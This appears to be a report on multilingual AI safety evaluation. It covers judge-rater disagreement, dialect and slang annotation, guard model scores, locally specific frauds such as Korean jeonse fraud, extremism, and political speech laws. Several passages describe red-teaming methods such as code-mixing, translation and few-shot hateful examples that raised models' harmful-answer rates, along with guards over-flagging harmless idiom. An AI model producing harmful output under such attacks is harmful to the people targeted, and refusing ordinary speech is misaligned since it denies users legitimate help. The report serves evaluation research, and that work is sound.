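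About half of all answers were also neither refusals nor harmful. For example, one model replied to a Kannada request for a phishing email with facts about the Kannada language. The requests about real-world harms mostly produced irrelevant answers, so their smaller rise may reflect confusion rather than understanding. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that translating elaborate attacks into Korean made them less effective. Distance from English, which Shukla and colleagues blame for the worst results, also does not explain why Gujarati did so much worse than its close relative Hindi.

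### Where LLM judges and human readers disagreed

Public AI institutes jointly tested two open models on more than 6,000 translated requests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with human readers in this test. The judge and the readers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin.

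The Japanese institute published the details for 400 requests. Readers found 81 unacceptable answers from one model, of which the judge caught 41, and 30 from the other, of which it caught 11. The judge never rejected an answer that the readers accepted, so it would have been useful for finding some of the failures but would have badly undercounted them. The readers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it and made the gap look smaller than it was.

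The judge's most common error was accepting an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway, which a fluent reader can catch. Some other errors took local knowledge to catch. The Cantonese reader, working in Canada, noted that the judge did not account for regional context or for the fact that some apparently private information is deliberately public. One copyright request concerned T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", whose Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was not a valid test there, however well it was translated. In Farsi, the judge rejected a story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version, in which the hero was called Caleb.

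*IndicSafe* also found a moderate gap between GPT-4o and bilingual annotators, with a kappa of 0.64. The paper attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67. In a later test of AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes used two LLM judges, but a second judge helps only where it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

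### Chemical, biological and cyber risks

Weapons instructions are not the easiest harm to test in a new language, even though the definition stays the same across languages and the form rarely matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, explains why in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

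A fluent reader can see that a model has given instructions for making a toxin but can't tell whether they would work. For these risks, the brief calls native fluency "necessary but not sufficient" and asks for scientific or technical expertise as well. It also recommends measuring uplift, meaning how much more users can do with the model than without it. Uplift depends on language, because a Korean answer that repeats a Korean textbook adds little, while the same answer in a language without such a textbook may add a great deal. The brief therefore proposes a separate baseline for each language, including what a web search in that language would find.

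Local controls on materials can also change how severe an answer is. Instructions for using a biological material may be of little practical help to an attacker in a country that restricts access to it, but they may be the main thing an attacker lacks in a country with no such controls. A grader who doesn't know the local rules could give the instructions the same low score in both cases.

Some harms require subject expertise, which is separate from both fluency and cultural knowledge. Judging a Thai laboratory procedure takes training in biology, so a microbiologist who knows no Thai can do it from a translation, but a translator without that training can't. Someone who knows how Thai suppliers check their customers may be unable to translate the procedure or judge it. Other harms need other specialists, such as a clinician for self-harm or a copyright lawyer for the Eliot request.

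A project could hire different people for the language, the science and the local knowledge, but secrecy makes that harder when the subject is weapons. The brief warns that every translator, annotation platform or machine translation service that handles a sensitive item could leak it, and that export controls may limit who can see it. One person with all three kinds of knowledge is therefore especially valuable, and the brief urges developers to help more people acquire that combination.

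The Frontier Model Forum offers advice rather than experimental results, and it acknowledges that much remains unknown about how culture affects these risks. Its example of cultural blind spots comes from a Singaporean exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got language models to give over 1,000 stereotyped answers. The exercise provides good evidence about prejudice, but little about how culture affects risks involving pathogens.

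Its argument for subject experts is stronger, and current practice seems to fall short of it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 red-teamers, and none reported red-teaming language models with anyone from outside computer science.

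## Does fluency in the standard language cover dialects, mixed languages and slang?

Language certificates usually test the variety that schools teach, but people often write online in another. Someone who has passed an exam in Modern Standard Arabic, Hindi or Malay may be able to correct a translated safety test but still misread the comments under a YouTube video.

### How everyday writing departs from the standard

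Arabic is one of the best-known cases of diglossia, in which a community uses one variety of a language for formal purposes and another in daily life. People use Modern Standard Arabic for news, contracts and schooling, but not in ordinary conversation. The everyday varieties differ widely. Bergman and Diab (2022), in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, compare the distance between Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic to that between Spanish and Romanian. People who have studied only the standard often have trouble talking with native speakers. Heritage speakers, who grew up abroad and learned Arabic at home, may speak a dialect but struggle with the standard.

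The Arabic phrase *yaʿtik al-ʿafya* literally wishes someone good health, and people in Syria and Lebanon use it that way, but in Morocco it means "go to hell". If a model ended a thank-you note with it, a rater from Damascus would accept the note and a rater from Casablanca might reject it, and both would have understood the Arabic correctly. Bergman and Diab also mention a common Moroccan slur that in Yemen means a popular kind of singing. A filter built from Moroccan posts could remove Yemeni songs, much as Facebook's ban on "kalar" removed posts about chickpeas.

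Arabic and Hindi typed in Latin letters have no agreed spelling, so one word can appear in several forms. In an experiment reported in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026), native speakers judged whether the writer of a romanised sentence came from their own country. Raters from the same country often disagreed with each other, especially the Moroccans.

Code-switching, or mixing languages, can happen inside a single word. *LionGuard* (2024), a paper on moderating posts in Singapore, explains a harmless Singlish forum comment about people having supper "after chionging". The verb joins a romanised Chinese word for rushing to the English ending "-ing". The comment also mentions "lao uncles" (old men) and ends with "liao", a particle meaning "already". Someone with a certificate in English or Chinese would understand only parts of it.

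Other writers choose words they hope moderators won't recognise. The BBC found people using coded slang to advertise sexual services in Kenyan TikTok livestreams, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BBC report alleges TikTok is profiting from sexual livestreams involving children*. Once moderators learn such a word, its users have a reason to replace it, so even a native speaker's knowledge can go out of date.

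### Do speakers of one Arabic dialect read another correctly?

Bergman and Diab, who worked at Meta, studied about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten Arab countries. Annotators living in Morocco labelled the posts hateful or harmless, and experts on each country then relabelled them. The annotators' labels matched the experts' most often on Moroccan posts, at 87%. The annotators were also more lenient towards Moroccan posts than towards those from any other country except Saudi Arabia. They may have understood the jokes and idioms better, or they may have given people like themselves the benefit of the doubt. However, the comparison favours Morocco because annotators can't reliably match labels that experts dispute, and the experts agreed with one another on 92% of Moroccan posts but only 64% of Egyptian ones.

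*The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (Abu Farha and Magdy, 2022) had a better answer key, because the writers of its 1,400 sentences had stated which variety they were using and whether they were being sarcastic. Twenty-two native Arabic speakers then labelled the sentences, with five labels for each. Egyptians recognised 88% of the Egyptian sentences, but they also labelled more than half of the sentences in every other variety as Egyptian, so their success partly reflects a tendency to answer "Egyptian". Levantine speakers recognised only 29% of the Levantine sentences and took 40% of them for Gulf Arabic.

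Annotators generally judged sarcasm best in their own dialect or in Egyptian, which many Arabs know from the media. Some groups, however, scored higher on a dialect they said they didn't know. The sample included only four speakers from North Africa west of Egypt and one from the Gulf, so the results for individual dialects are weak evidence.

Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, analysed 15 sets of labels from projects that had assigned texts to Arabic speakers at random. In eight of the twelve sets that concerned matters such as sarcasm, sentiment and hate speech, annotators agreed less as the text moved further from standard Arabic. Agreement fell most consistently for texts that most annotators had judged neutral or inoffensive. A reader can spot an insult like "you insect" in a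 sentence she only half understands, but she must understand all of it to know that it contains no insult. A rater from a different country than the writer may therefore catch crude abuse well enough but be less reliable at recognising harmless posts.

Keleg and colleagues recommend sending strongly dialectal texts to native speakers of that dialect first and letting any Arabic speaker label texts close to the standard. In practice, dataset builders match annotators to dialects in several ways:

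- For *NADI 2024* (2024), a dialect identification project, three native speakers from each of ten countries labelled all 1,120 tweets.
- Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, used regional teams, but the Syrian team also handled Palestinian Arabic.
- *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) allowed annotators to work on a dialect other than their own if they had lived in the country, in practice for 13 to 24 years.

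Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, chose annotators more strictly. Their dataset, MuDAS, contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, labelled for sexism. In their first pilot, annotators only had to live in the right country, and some gave markedly different labels from the rest. The researchers then required annotators to have been born in that country, live there and hold its nationality.

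Matching annotators to dialects doesn't help if posts go to the wrong country's team. Bergman and Diab sorted posts mainly by the user's internet address, and the experts judged that 74% of the Arabic posts in the Saudi set were not Saudi. Annotators therefore need a way to pass on posts they aren't qualified to read.

Even the closely matched annotators of MuDAS disagreed on 34% of comments. Each had labelled at least 95% of the clear test cases correctly, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The three Moroccan annotators each labelled between 33% and 55% of the Moroccan comments sexist, which suggests that they understood the words but had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist.

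### Singlish and Singapore's other languages

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced RabakBench, a test of guard models in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They collected Singlish comments from local forums, turned some into requests, and used language models to write further examples that existing filters misjudged. Three language models labelled the resulting 1,341 examples by majority vote. On a trial set of 50 examples, each model's agreement with the consensus of six people fluent in Singlish was about 0.7 (kappa). GPT-4o mini then translated the examples into the other three languages, guided by translations that local language professionals had chosen or written.

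Chua and colleagues tested 13 guard models and moderation services. Five of them scored as follows (100 is perfect):

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |

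The last two were among the newest and had the highest averages. WildGuard averaged 47, compared with 86 on English tests. Chua and colleagues cite this drop as evidence that guards fail on regional vernaculars, but WildGuard scored 79 on Singlish and lost most of its points on Malay and Tamil. It mainly failed because it couldn't handle those two languages at all, which a tester fluent in standard Tamil would have noticed.

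The high scores are weak evidence that the guards avoid over-flagging. Since 76.6% of the examples are unsafe, a guard that flagged every example would score about 87, more than any of the 13 guards averaged. Local idiom causes guards to over-flag. Most of them treated a Singlish exaggeration about jumping onto the train tracks as a serious sign of self-harm, although the human annotators recognised it as a common way to express frustration.

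*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in the same languages and in English. Its test, SGToxicGuard, has three tasks: replying to a hateful statement, filling in the group that a hateful statement is about, and rewriting such a statement as a tweet. In the first task, no model gave hateful replies more than 3% of the time in English. SeaLLM, which its developers had tuned for Southeast Asian languages, gave hateful replies 8.8% of the time in Singlish and 14.6% in Tamil, more than any general-purpose model in either language.

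Hu and colleagues then showed the models two hateful replies as examples before asking for another. SEA-LION, the other regional model, gave hateful replies 26.4% of the time in Singlish and 58.4% in Tamil, up from 0.1% in both. A model can evidently learn a region's languages without learning to refuse reliably in them. With these examples, all six models gave hateful replies more often in Tamil than in Singlish, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini gave hateful replies less than 1% of the time in every language, but it also judged the replies, so that result needs an independent check.

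### Nigerian Pidgin and mixed Hindi and English

Models may cope better with Singlish than with Tamil because so much of Singlish is English. Nigerian Pidgin also shares many words with English, and results from Nigeria show a similar difference between Pidgin and Yoruba. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests about Nigerian subjects and had them translated into Yoruba and Pidgin. Native speakers rated a sample of 2,160 answers from six older models on whether the answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request.

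Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 34% of the English requests, 46% of the Pidgin ones and 11% of the Yoruba ones. The low Yoruba rate is weak evidence that the model is safer in that language, because the raters judged that it had understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests, compared with half of the Pidgin ones. Qwen3 32B understood most of the Pidgin requests, yet its rate of harmful answers more than doubled, from 13% in English to 28% in Pidgin. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything in all three languages, and its rate of harmful answers never exceeded 13%.

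Among the six models, those that understood Pidgin better tended to give fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.76). This supports the view that better models will solve much of the problem, but six models are too few to establish a pattern. The ratings of understanding are also doubtful, because the raters judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English requests.

Mixing Hindi with English can also weaken a model's refusals. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) compared English requests about local harms with versions that mixed in other languages, including Hindi. It tested three small models. Average attack success rose from 37% to 69% on one, from 75% to 84% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 74% to 85% on Mistral 7B. With Hindi, Llama's rate reached 93%. Llama and Mistral already answered about three quarters of the English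 requests harmfully, so they had few refusals to weaken. The experiment also can't establish how current models would behave.

*Code Mixologist* (2026), a review of research on mixed-language models, attributes part of the weakness to defences that depend on keywords. Some testers now routinely include mixed language. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes testers questioning a Thai bank's staff-benefits chatbot in Thai, romanised Thai, English and a mix of Thai and English. The reported failure occurred in Thai, when the chatbot named particular shares in a way that resembled investment advice, so testing the vernacular doesn't replace testing the standard language.

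### How well stronger models read dialect

On MuDAS, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 (1 is perfect) across the three dialects after seeing 24 labelled examples. The best conventionally trained Arabic classifier of the same type scored 0.77 after training on roughly 1,500 comments per dialect. Four chat models built for Arabic did worse than both, and on the combined test none of them beat a simple method based on word frequencies. General ability helped more than specialisation in Arabic, although a modest number of labels from native speakers brought a much smaller model close to GPT-5.6 Terra's score.

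GPT-5.6 Terra's typical mistake was to flag religious advice about modest dress or neutral debate about gender roles as sexist. Giving it the annotators' definition of sexism reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. A model that makes this mistake may interpret every word of the dialect correctly but apply a different definition of sexism, so a larger vocabulary won't correct the mistake.

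Zaghouani and colleagues offer the most encouraging evidence about how models answer harmful requests. They sent 500 requests in standard Arabic and five dialects to seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that only 0.2% to 4.6% of answers were unsafe. But GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and its agreement with a human annotator was only 0.44 (kappa). The researchers consider the unsafe-answer rates conservative, so the true rates were probably higher.

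They also trained a classifier to separate safe from unsafe requests. It scored at least 0.95 in every variety except Moroccan Arabic, where it scored 0.85. They suggest a lack of training data as one reason, but their dataset contains more Moroccan examples than Egyptian, Algerian or Palestinian ones. The classifier could separate the Algerian and Palestinian examples by topic alone, because all the safe ones concern adult content and none of the unsafe ones do. Syrian Arabic is a fairer comparison because its safe and unsafe examples share topics, as the Moroccan ones do. The classifier scored 0.96 there, with about twice as many examples, so Moroccan Arabic is probably harder for it.

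### Who knows the newest words?

Sheng mixes English, Swahili and words from other Kenyan languages. According to *RideKE* (2025), it began among young people in working-class parts of Nairobi and has since spread to other ages and social groups. Mwanaspoti's *Why Kiswahili content moderation is nightmare for social media giants* notes that it changes quickly and has many variants. In *Beyond Metrics* (2024), models interpreted one harmless word from a Kenyan chat as "it's all good", as a greeting and as "has been organized". Newer models would probably do better with that word, but they can't learn a word from training data that was collected before the word came into use.

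Speaking Swahili natively is not always enough to moderate Swahili content. KICTANet's *Content Moderation of Kiswahili on Social Media Platforms* reports that TikTok tried to take local context into account, but its reliance on mainly Kenyan moderators limited this effort. JamiiForums, an East African platform, instead employed native moderators from each country.

Developers can give a model slang that someone has already noticed. *LionGuard 2* (2025) included derogatory Singaporean terms, each with a one-line definition, in its instructions for labelling posts. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, used a prompt to expand lists of abusive keywords, then asked reviewers familiar with each country to add missing expressions, particularly coded language and local slang. The researchers evidently expected the expanded lists to miss some of these.

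Knowing a vernacular is mostly a linguistic skill. Millions of people share the grammar and ordinary vocabulary of Moroccan Arabic, Singlish or Nigerian Pidgin. Outsiders can learn them, and models improve at them with better training. Current coded slang is different because knowing it depends on regular contact with the people who use it. A 20-year-old in Nairobi who follows the right accounts picks it up without trying. Projects that need this knowledge should recruit by age, city and online community as well as by native language, and replace people who no longer keep up with the slang. They can test candidates by asking them to explain a page of online comments from the past month.

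## What does knowledge of local crime, extremism and fraud add to testing?

A person who can explain recent slang may still know little about local crime. Someone can understand every word of a fraudulent lease without seeing the fraud, and a translator who has never heard of a type of crime won't think to test for it.

### Jeonse fraud in Korea

Many Korean tenants pay their landlord a large deposit instead of monthly rent, a system called jeonse. The deposit is often 60 to 80% of the home's value, and the landlord returns all of it when the lease ends, usually after two years. According to Park's *Jeonse* (2026), the system spread in the 1970s, when ordinary families had little access to mortgages. Landlords treated the deposits as interest-free loans, and tenants kept their savings.

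The tenant has to trust that the landlord will have the money two years later. Suppose a tenant pays a deposit of 210 million won on a home worth 300 million, and a bank already has a mortgage of 150 million on it. If the landlord runs out of money and the home sells at auction for 270 million, the bank takes its 150 million first, leaving 120 million for the tenant, who loses 90 million. Dishonest landlords therefore have a reason to hide earlier debts. Some lease one home to several tenants at once, or rent out a home they have handed to a trust company as security for a loan.

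The best-known offender, Nam Heon-gi, controlled about 2,700 homes in Incheon and defrauded 820 tenants of 58.9 billion won (about $44 million). He put in little of his own money and used tenants' deposits to buy more homes, which worked only while new tenants kept arriving.

The government had recognised 42,039 victims of jeonse fraud by 12 November 2026, according to *전세사기 피해자 누적 4만 2039명…피해주택 매입 1만 1542호* (임, 2026). *MOLIT Approves Support for 658 Jeonse Fraud Victims in August* (Financial News, 2026) reports that the responsible committee had accepted 59% of reviewed cases by the end of August. The other 41% were not all false alarms, because the committee also turns away tenants who can recover the whole deposit through insurance.

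An English safety test might include a request for help with a rental scam in which someone advertises a flat they don't own, takes a deposit and disappears. Even a perfect Korean translation of that request would not cover jeonse fraud, in which the flat is real, the landlord often owns it, and the tenant may live there for two years before anything goes wrong. A request for help with jeonse fraud can therefore look like a landlord asking for help with ordinary paperwork.

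*XL-SafetyBench* has a category for jeonse fraud, but in its example request the user says they want to steal tenants' money. The disguised version is framed as a research project but is still openly about property fraud. A model could refuse both without knowing what jeonse is. Attack success was only about one percentage point higher in the benchmark's country-specific categories than in those shared by all countries. If requests in the other categories are similarly explicit, that may help to explain the small difference, although the shared requests also contained local details. A harder test would ask for a friendly message assuring a tenant that the building has no significant debts, without mentioning fraud.

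### Digital arrests in India

In India, criminals pose as police or court officials and tell people that they are under "digital arrest". Victims stay at home and transfer money to avoid a real arrest. The Supreme Court of India (2025) described the scheme as a criminal enterprise involving forged judicial documents and extortion, especially of older people. ThePrint describes a 76-year-old widow who allegedly lost 16.4 million rupees. A government submission put total losses at roughly 30 billion rupees, according to The Free Press Journal.

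The evidence that these criminals use AI is thin. Supreme Today AI's *Investigation of Digital Arrest Scams* reports that they often use deepfakes or AI-generated voices, but there is better evidence for the forged documents. A chatbot could help with those just by writing good official prose. A fake court notice may be in flawless English or Hindi, so to spot it a reader needs to know what Indian courts and police really send people, and that they don't arrest anyone by phone.

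Complaints about digital arrest scams fell from 123,672 in 2024 to 58,239 in 2025 and 16,377 in the first half of 2026, according to SCC Online's *From RBI SOPs to a Call "Kill Switch"* (2026). If complaints continue at the same rate, the 2026 total will be about a quarter of the 2024 figure. Some victims never complain, but reported losses fell as well. A team still using a 2024 list of Indian scams, which would probably have digital arrest near the top, could be spending much of its effort on a shrinking problem. Someone who follows the complaints could tell the team which scams are growing.

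### Scam compounds and romance fraud

Some fraud is much less local. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in July 2026 that online scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026) gives the estimate for 2023 as $18 billion to $38 billion, so losses grew roughly three- to fivefold in two years. The main hubs are Cambodia and Myanmar, where gangs run romance and cryptocurrency investment scams, often from fortified compounds, and force some of their workers to take part.

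The gangs first targeted Chinese speakers and later people worldwide. According to *Asian Online Scam Victims Lost Upto $114 Billion In 2025* (2026), they have recruited or trafficked scammers from at least 80 countries and territories, and AI translation tools have helped them. The Associated Press's *International criminal groups use technology to expand in and beyond Asia* (2026) reports that some use generative AI and deepfakes for sexual extortion.

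A model can therefore help a scammer by translating. Real couples need affectionate messages translated into Thai every day, and no single message is harmful. The fraud is in the sequence of messages, which typically begins with a friendly greeting and leads, perhaps weeks later, to an investment tip. An investigator who has read whole scam conversations could help testers write realistic ones. The testers could then check whether a model detects the pattern and whether it still translates for real couples.

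West Africa has a long history of romance fraud, but offenders there may come from elsewhere. Fortune, reporting on an earlier UN study, says police in Nigeria arrested people from East and Southeast Asia on suspicion of romance and cryptocurrency scams in raids in late 2024 and early 2025. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, lists an INTERPOL operation against online scams in Africa that led to 651 arrests and recovered $4.3 million. It also notes that syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools to other criminals.

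If gangs in different countries buy the same tools and scripts, a test of cryptocurrency romance fraud may need little more than good translation and local names, and one specialist could advise on it for a dozen countries. But jeonse fraud depends on Korean leases and property records, so knowing about scams in Cambodia would be of little help in testing for it.

### Extremism beyond the familiar movements

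Someone in London or San Francisco writing tests on violent extremism will probably think first of jihadists and white supremacists. Other countries have movements that person may never have heard of, and some of their messages look harmless to outsiders.

ETA, an armed Basque separatist group that killed more than 800 people, disbanded in 2018. When its prisoners came home, supporters sometimes held a public *ongi etorri*, which is Basque for "welcome". Many relatives of ETA's victims saw these receptions as tributes to murderers. The same words could appear on a poster in a tourist office, and "welcome" would be the correct translation in both cases, so a reader can't judge such a poster without knowing who is being welcomed.

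In Germany, the Reichsbürger ("citizens of the Reich") deny that the present German state is legitimate. In December 2022 police arrested 25 people over an alleged plot, linked to the movement, to overthrow the government. Some Reichsbürger send tax offices and courts long pseudo-legal letters that a reader could mistake for the work of a harmless eccentric. Most people who write an angry letter to a tax office have nothing to do with the movement, so a tester needs to know which legal claims are typical of it.

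Cow vigilantes in India attack people, many of them Muslims, they suspect of slaughtering cattle or transporting them for slaughter. Suppose a user asks a model for a Hindi message telling neighbours to look out for a particular lorry that carries cattle at night. Farmers worried about theft might send the same message, but in a district where vigilantes have beaten drivers, a mob could also use it to identify which lorry to stop.

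*XL-SafetyBench* covers these three movements and India's Maoist insurgents, the Naxalites, but none of its 25 shared categories is about terrorism or extremist recruitment. It places the Reichsbürger under crime, cow vigilantes under hate, and ETA and the Naxalites under socioeconomic conflict. These placements are reasonable, but they make it hard to compare how well models handle extremism in different countries. The test also includes a country's extremists only if they are on that country's short list of local topics.

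Organisations that study extremism could help fill such gaps. Tech Against Terrorism helps internet companies recognise and deal with terrorist material, and the Global Network on Extremism and Technology publishes analysis by researchers who often specialise in one region or movement. A team could ask a specialist which groups are active, which phrases and symbols they use now, and which of those ordinary people also use. Without the last answer, a test may reward a model for refusing to write ordinary phrases, such as the Basque for "welcome".

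### Who knows how the crimes work?

People have usually heard of their own country's notorious crimes but don't necessarily know how they work. Korea has recognised fewer than one in 1,000 of its people as victims of jeonse fraud, and most of the others know about it mainly from the news.

Even people signing a jeonse contract can miss the danger. Financial News (2026) describes a tenant, Mr Kim, whose home went to auction. When he added up the deposits other tenants had already paid, they came to about 1.4 billion won, about 500 million more than he had been told. All four homes he had viewed before signing also went to auction. Mr Kim knew Korean and was familiar with Korean life, but he didn't have a reliable figure for the other deposits.

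A clever fraud can also fool people who know the subject well. UN News (2026) reports that Kim Sawyer, a former university professor in Melbourne, was deceived by a scammer who had a British accent and used the right financial terms. Sawyer and his wife were both experienced investors. Afterwards, victims can describe exactly what convinced them, which few other people can.

Victims' groups can bring such people into a project, but which victims are needed depends on the crime. About 76% of the recognised victims of jeonse (lease deposit) fraud in South Korea are under 40, while India's Supreme Court was especially concerned about older people targeted by callers posing as police. A team of graduate students might therefore include someone who nearly signed a fraudulent lease in Seoul, but probably nobody who has been kept on the phone by a fake police officer in Delhi.

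Police and fraud investigators can see parts of a fraud that individual victims can't. In one digital-arrest case, India's Central Bureau of Investigation traced 238 victims and 67 bank accounts that received their money. But an agency's files reflect the cases it accepts. The bureau's threshold for starting an investigation was 100 million rupees, and a government committee has asked it to consider a lower one. An expert who has worked only on cases of that size might know little about scams that take a month's wages from a labourer.

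People who advise the public may know more about small or attempted frauds. Korea's land ministry, for instance, plans to have eight support centres check property records and contracts for tenants before they sign. Advisers there should see suspicious contracts that never become police cases because the tenant decides not to sign. Investigative journalists can follow a network across borders and, unlike serving police officers, can usually talk about what they have found. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) describes syndicates that share finances and infrastructure across several kinds of crime, links that victims of any one scam would be unlikely to notice.

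A foreigner may be the better expert on crimes like these. NDTV reports that syndicates of mostly Chinese origin run the fraud in Southeast Asia. A Mandarin-speaking investigator from Singapore could easily know more about a scam compound in Cambodia than a Cambodian shopkeeper across the road. But that investigator might not know whether a scam script in Hindi sounds like a police officer in Delhi.

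A professional background does not guarantee good faith either. One recent suspect in a jeonse case is a former criminal investigator at the Seoul Central District Prosecutors' Office, who allegedly failed to return 3.2 billion won to 25 tenants. Teams should vet everyone they show harmful answers to, whatever their credentials.

### What these experts do in a project

Crime experts are most useful at the start, when the team chooses what to test. They can rank crimes by complaints, losses and growth, and point out those that have not reached the newspapers. For *XL-SafetyBench*, a model searched the web for local categories and two native speakers per country rated them. These raters had lived in the country for at least 15 years and had a degree and expertise in a field such as law, linguistics or computer science, but did not need experience with crime or extremism. Their background was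 probably enough to recognise jeonse fraud as a serious problem, but it may not have been enough for some other topics, such as money laundering through hawala, an informal money transfer system, because an educated Indian may know the word without knowing how criminals use the system.

Experts can also judge whether a request is plausible. The raters had to say whether a native speaker could have written each request, while an investigator can say whether an offender would need to make it. A request in perfect colloquial Korean may still ask for something that every fraudster already knows, or for a document that nobody has used since the rules changed.

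The hardest job is rating how much an answer would help an offender. This applies the Frontier Model Forum's idea of uplift to fraud. Under the benchmark's guidelines, checkers considered whether a motivated person could use the answer to get closer to the harmful goal. Suppose a model responds to a request about jeonse fraud with six pieces of advice. A resident might rate the answer as very dangerous because it reads like a manual. An investigator might notice that five of the six appear in official warnings to tenants and that the sixth no longer works, so the answer adds almost nothing. They might disagree the other way about a polite one-page letter in Hindi that looks like a dull official notice to the resident but a usable forgery to the investigator.

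The expert can do all this without teaching the team how to commit crimes. Public warnings and closed court cases contain enough detail to write most test requests, and the expert can rate answers without explaining how to improve them. The work also doesn't require a full-time post, since one session may be enough, as in survey translation.

A team that doubts whether investigators are worth their fees could run an inexpensive test. It could ask two investigators and two ordinary residents to rate the same 100 answers separately, then compare their ratings with what offenders did in closed cases. If the residents do as well as the investigators on romance fraud but not on jeonse fraud, the team could hire investigators only for jeonse fraud.

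## Who decides what is politically sensitive?

An investigator can explain jeonse fraud without taking sides, because nobody in Korea argues that tenants should lose their deposits. Political speech is more contested. Thais, for example, disagree about whether mocking the king should be a crime. A Thai lawyer can still say that people go to prison for it without taking a side, since the king's supporters and critics both accept that fact. But a lawyer who adds that a model should therefore refuse to write jokes mocking him is taking a side.

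Safety tests can easily fail to distinguish writing that is legally risky from writing that is wrong. A rater who marks a poem about the king "harmful" may mean that it could get its author arrested, or that nobody should write it. A model can write the poem and warn the user about the law, which addresses the legal risk without treating the poem as wrong.

### Thailand's lèse-majesté law

Article 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code sets a prison term of three to 15 years for anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the king, queen, heir or regent. *The unsayable* (2026), by FIDH, a human rights federation that wants the law changed, counts at least 461 people prosecuted and 199 sentenced to prison between May 2014 and July 2026. Arnon Nampa, a human rights lawyer, has received prison sentences totaling more than 31 years for speeches and posts that called for reform of the monarchy.

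The courts also apply the law to speech that isn't abusive. On 4 December 2026 a court sentenced a former factory worker to three years in prison for sharing a Facebook post in 2020, according to *Palace budget 112* (2026), an entry on the campaigning blog Political Prisoners in Thailand. The post asked people to sign a petition for a review of the monarchy's budget.

Even a Thai lawyer can't say exactly what the law covers. In October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a two-year sentence for a woman who, at 19, had posted a tweet about the late King Bhumibol. The same blog's *Another dead king 112 conviction* (2026) points out that the law doesn't mention dead kings. The tweet showed his picture with a caption asking people to remember "what I did", which the prosecutor read as an accusation of murder. Seeing that meaning takes cultural knowledge, as with the gardening poster, but here the state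 used that knowledge to imprison someone.

A provincial court read the law more narrowly in November and dismissed a case against an activist who had raised a three-finger protest salute in front of Princess Sirindhorn, according to *No 112 cover for Sirindhorn* (2026) on the same blog. The court held that the law doesn't protect the princess, and that the salute was insulting but not defamatory.

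Private citizens also help decide what is sensitive, because anyone can file a complaint. *It's wrong 112* (Political Prisoners in Thailand, 2026) describes a woman who faces charges over Facebook videos after a complaint from a man she had a long-running personal quarrel with.

### China's content rules

China treats political sensitivity as a matter of AI safety. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 safety risks. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Later groups cover discrimination, privacy and other harms that appear in most taxonomies.

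The standard requires developers to build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank and no more than 5% in the second. The second bank covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model can't pass by refusing everything about politics. Assessors test at least 300 questions from each bank, and in a sample of 300 the model may make at most 15 errors. In a separate test, at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks.

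Much of this is good test design. People with local knowledge wrote the list, developers must update their question banks every month, and the test measures over-refusal. But the method does not distinguish between protecting a minority from hatred and protecting a government from criticism. Making that distinction requires an argument about what belongs on the list.

### When two sides forbid opposite things

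Turkish prosecutors have charged people with insulting the nation for describing the mass killing of Armenians that began in 1915 as genocide. Cyprus has made it a crime to deny that the killing was genocide. A model that followed local law everywhere would avoid the word with a user in Istanbul and use it with a user in Limassol.

A rater in Beijing could mark the sentence "Taiwan is an independent country" as separatism under the Chinese standard. A rater in Taipei, where people say it freely, might object to the claim that Taiwan is a province of the People's Republic. Both raters speak Mandarin and know the dispute well, so better language skills or more knowledge wouldn't resolve their disagreement. A neutral account of both positions would satisfy many users but violate a rule that forbids one of the positions.

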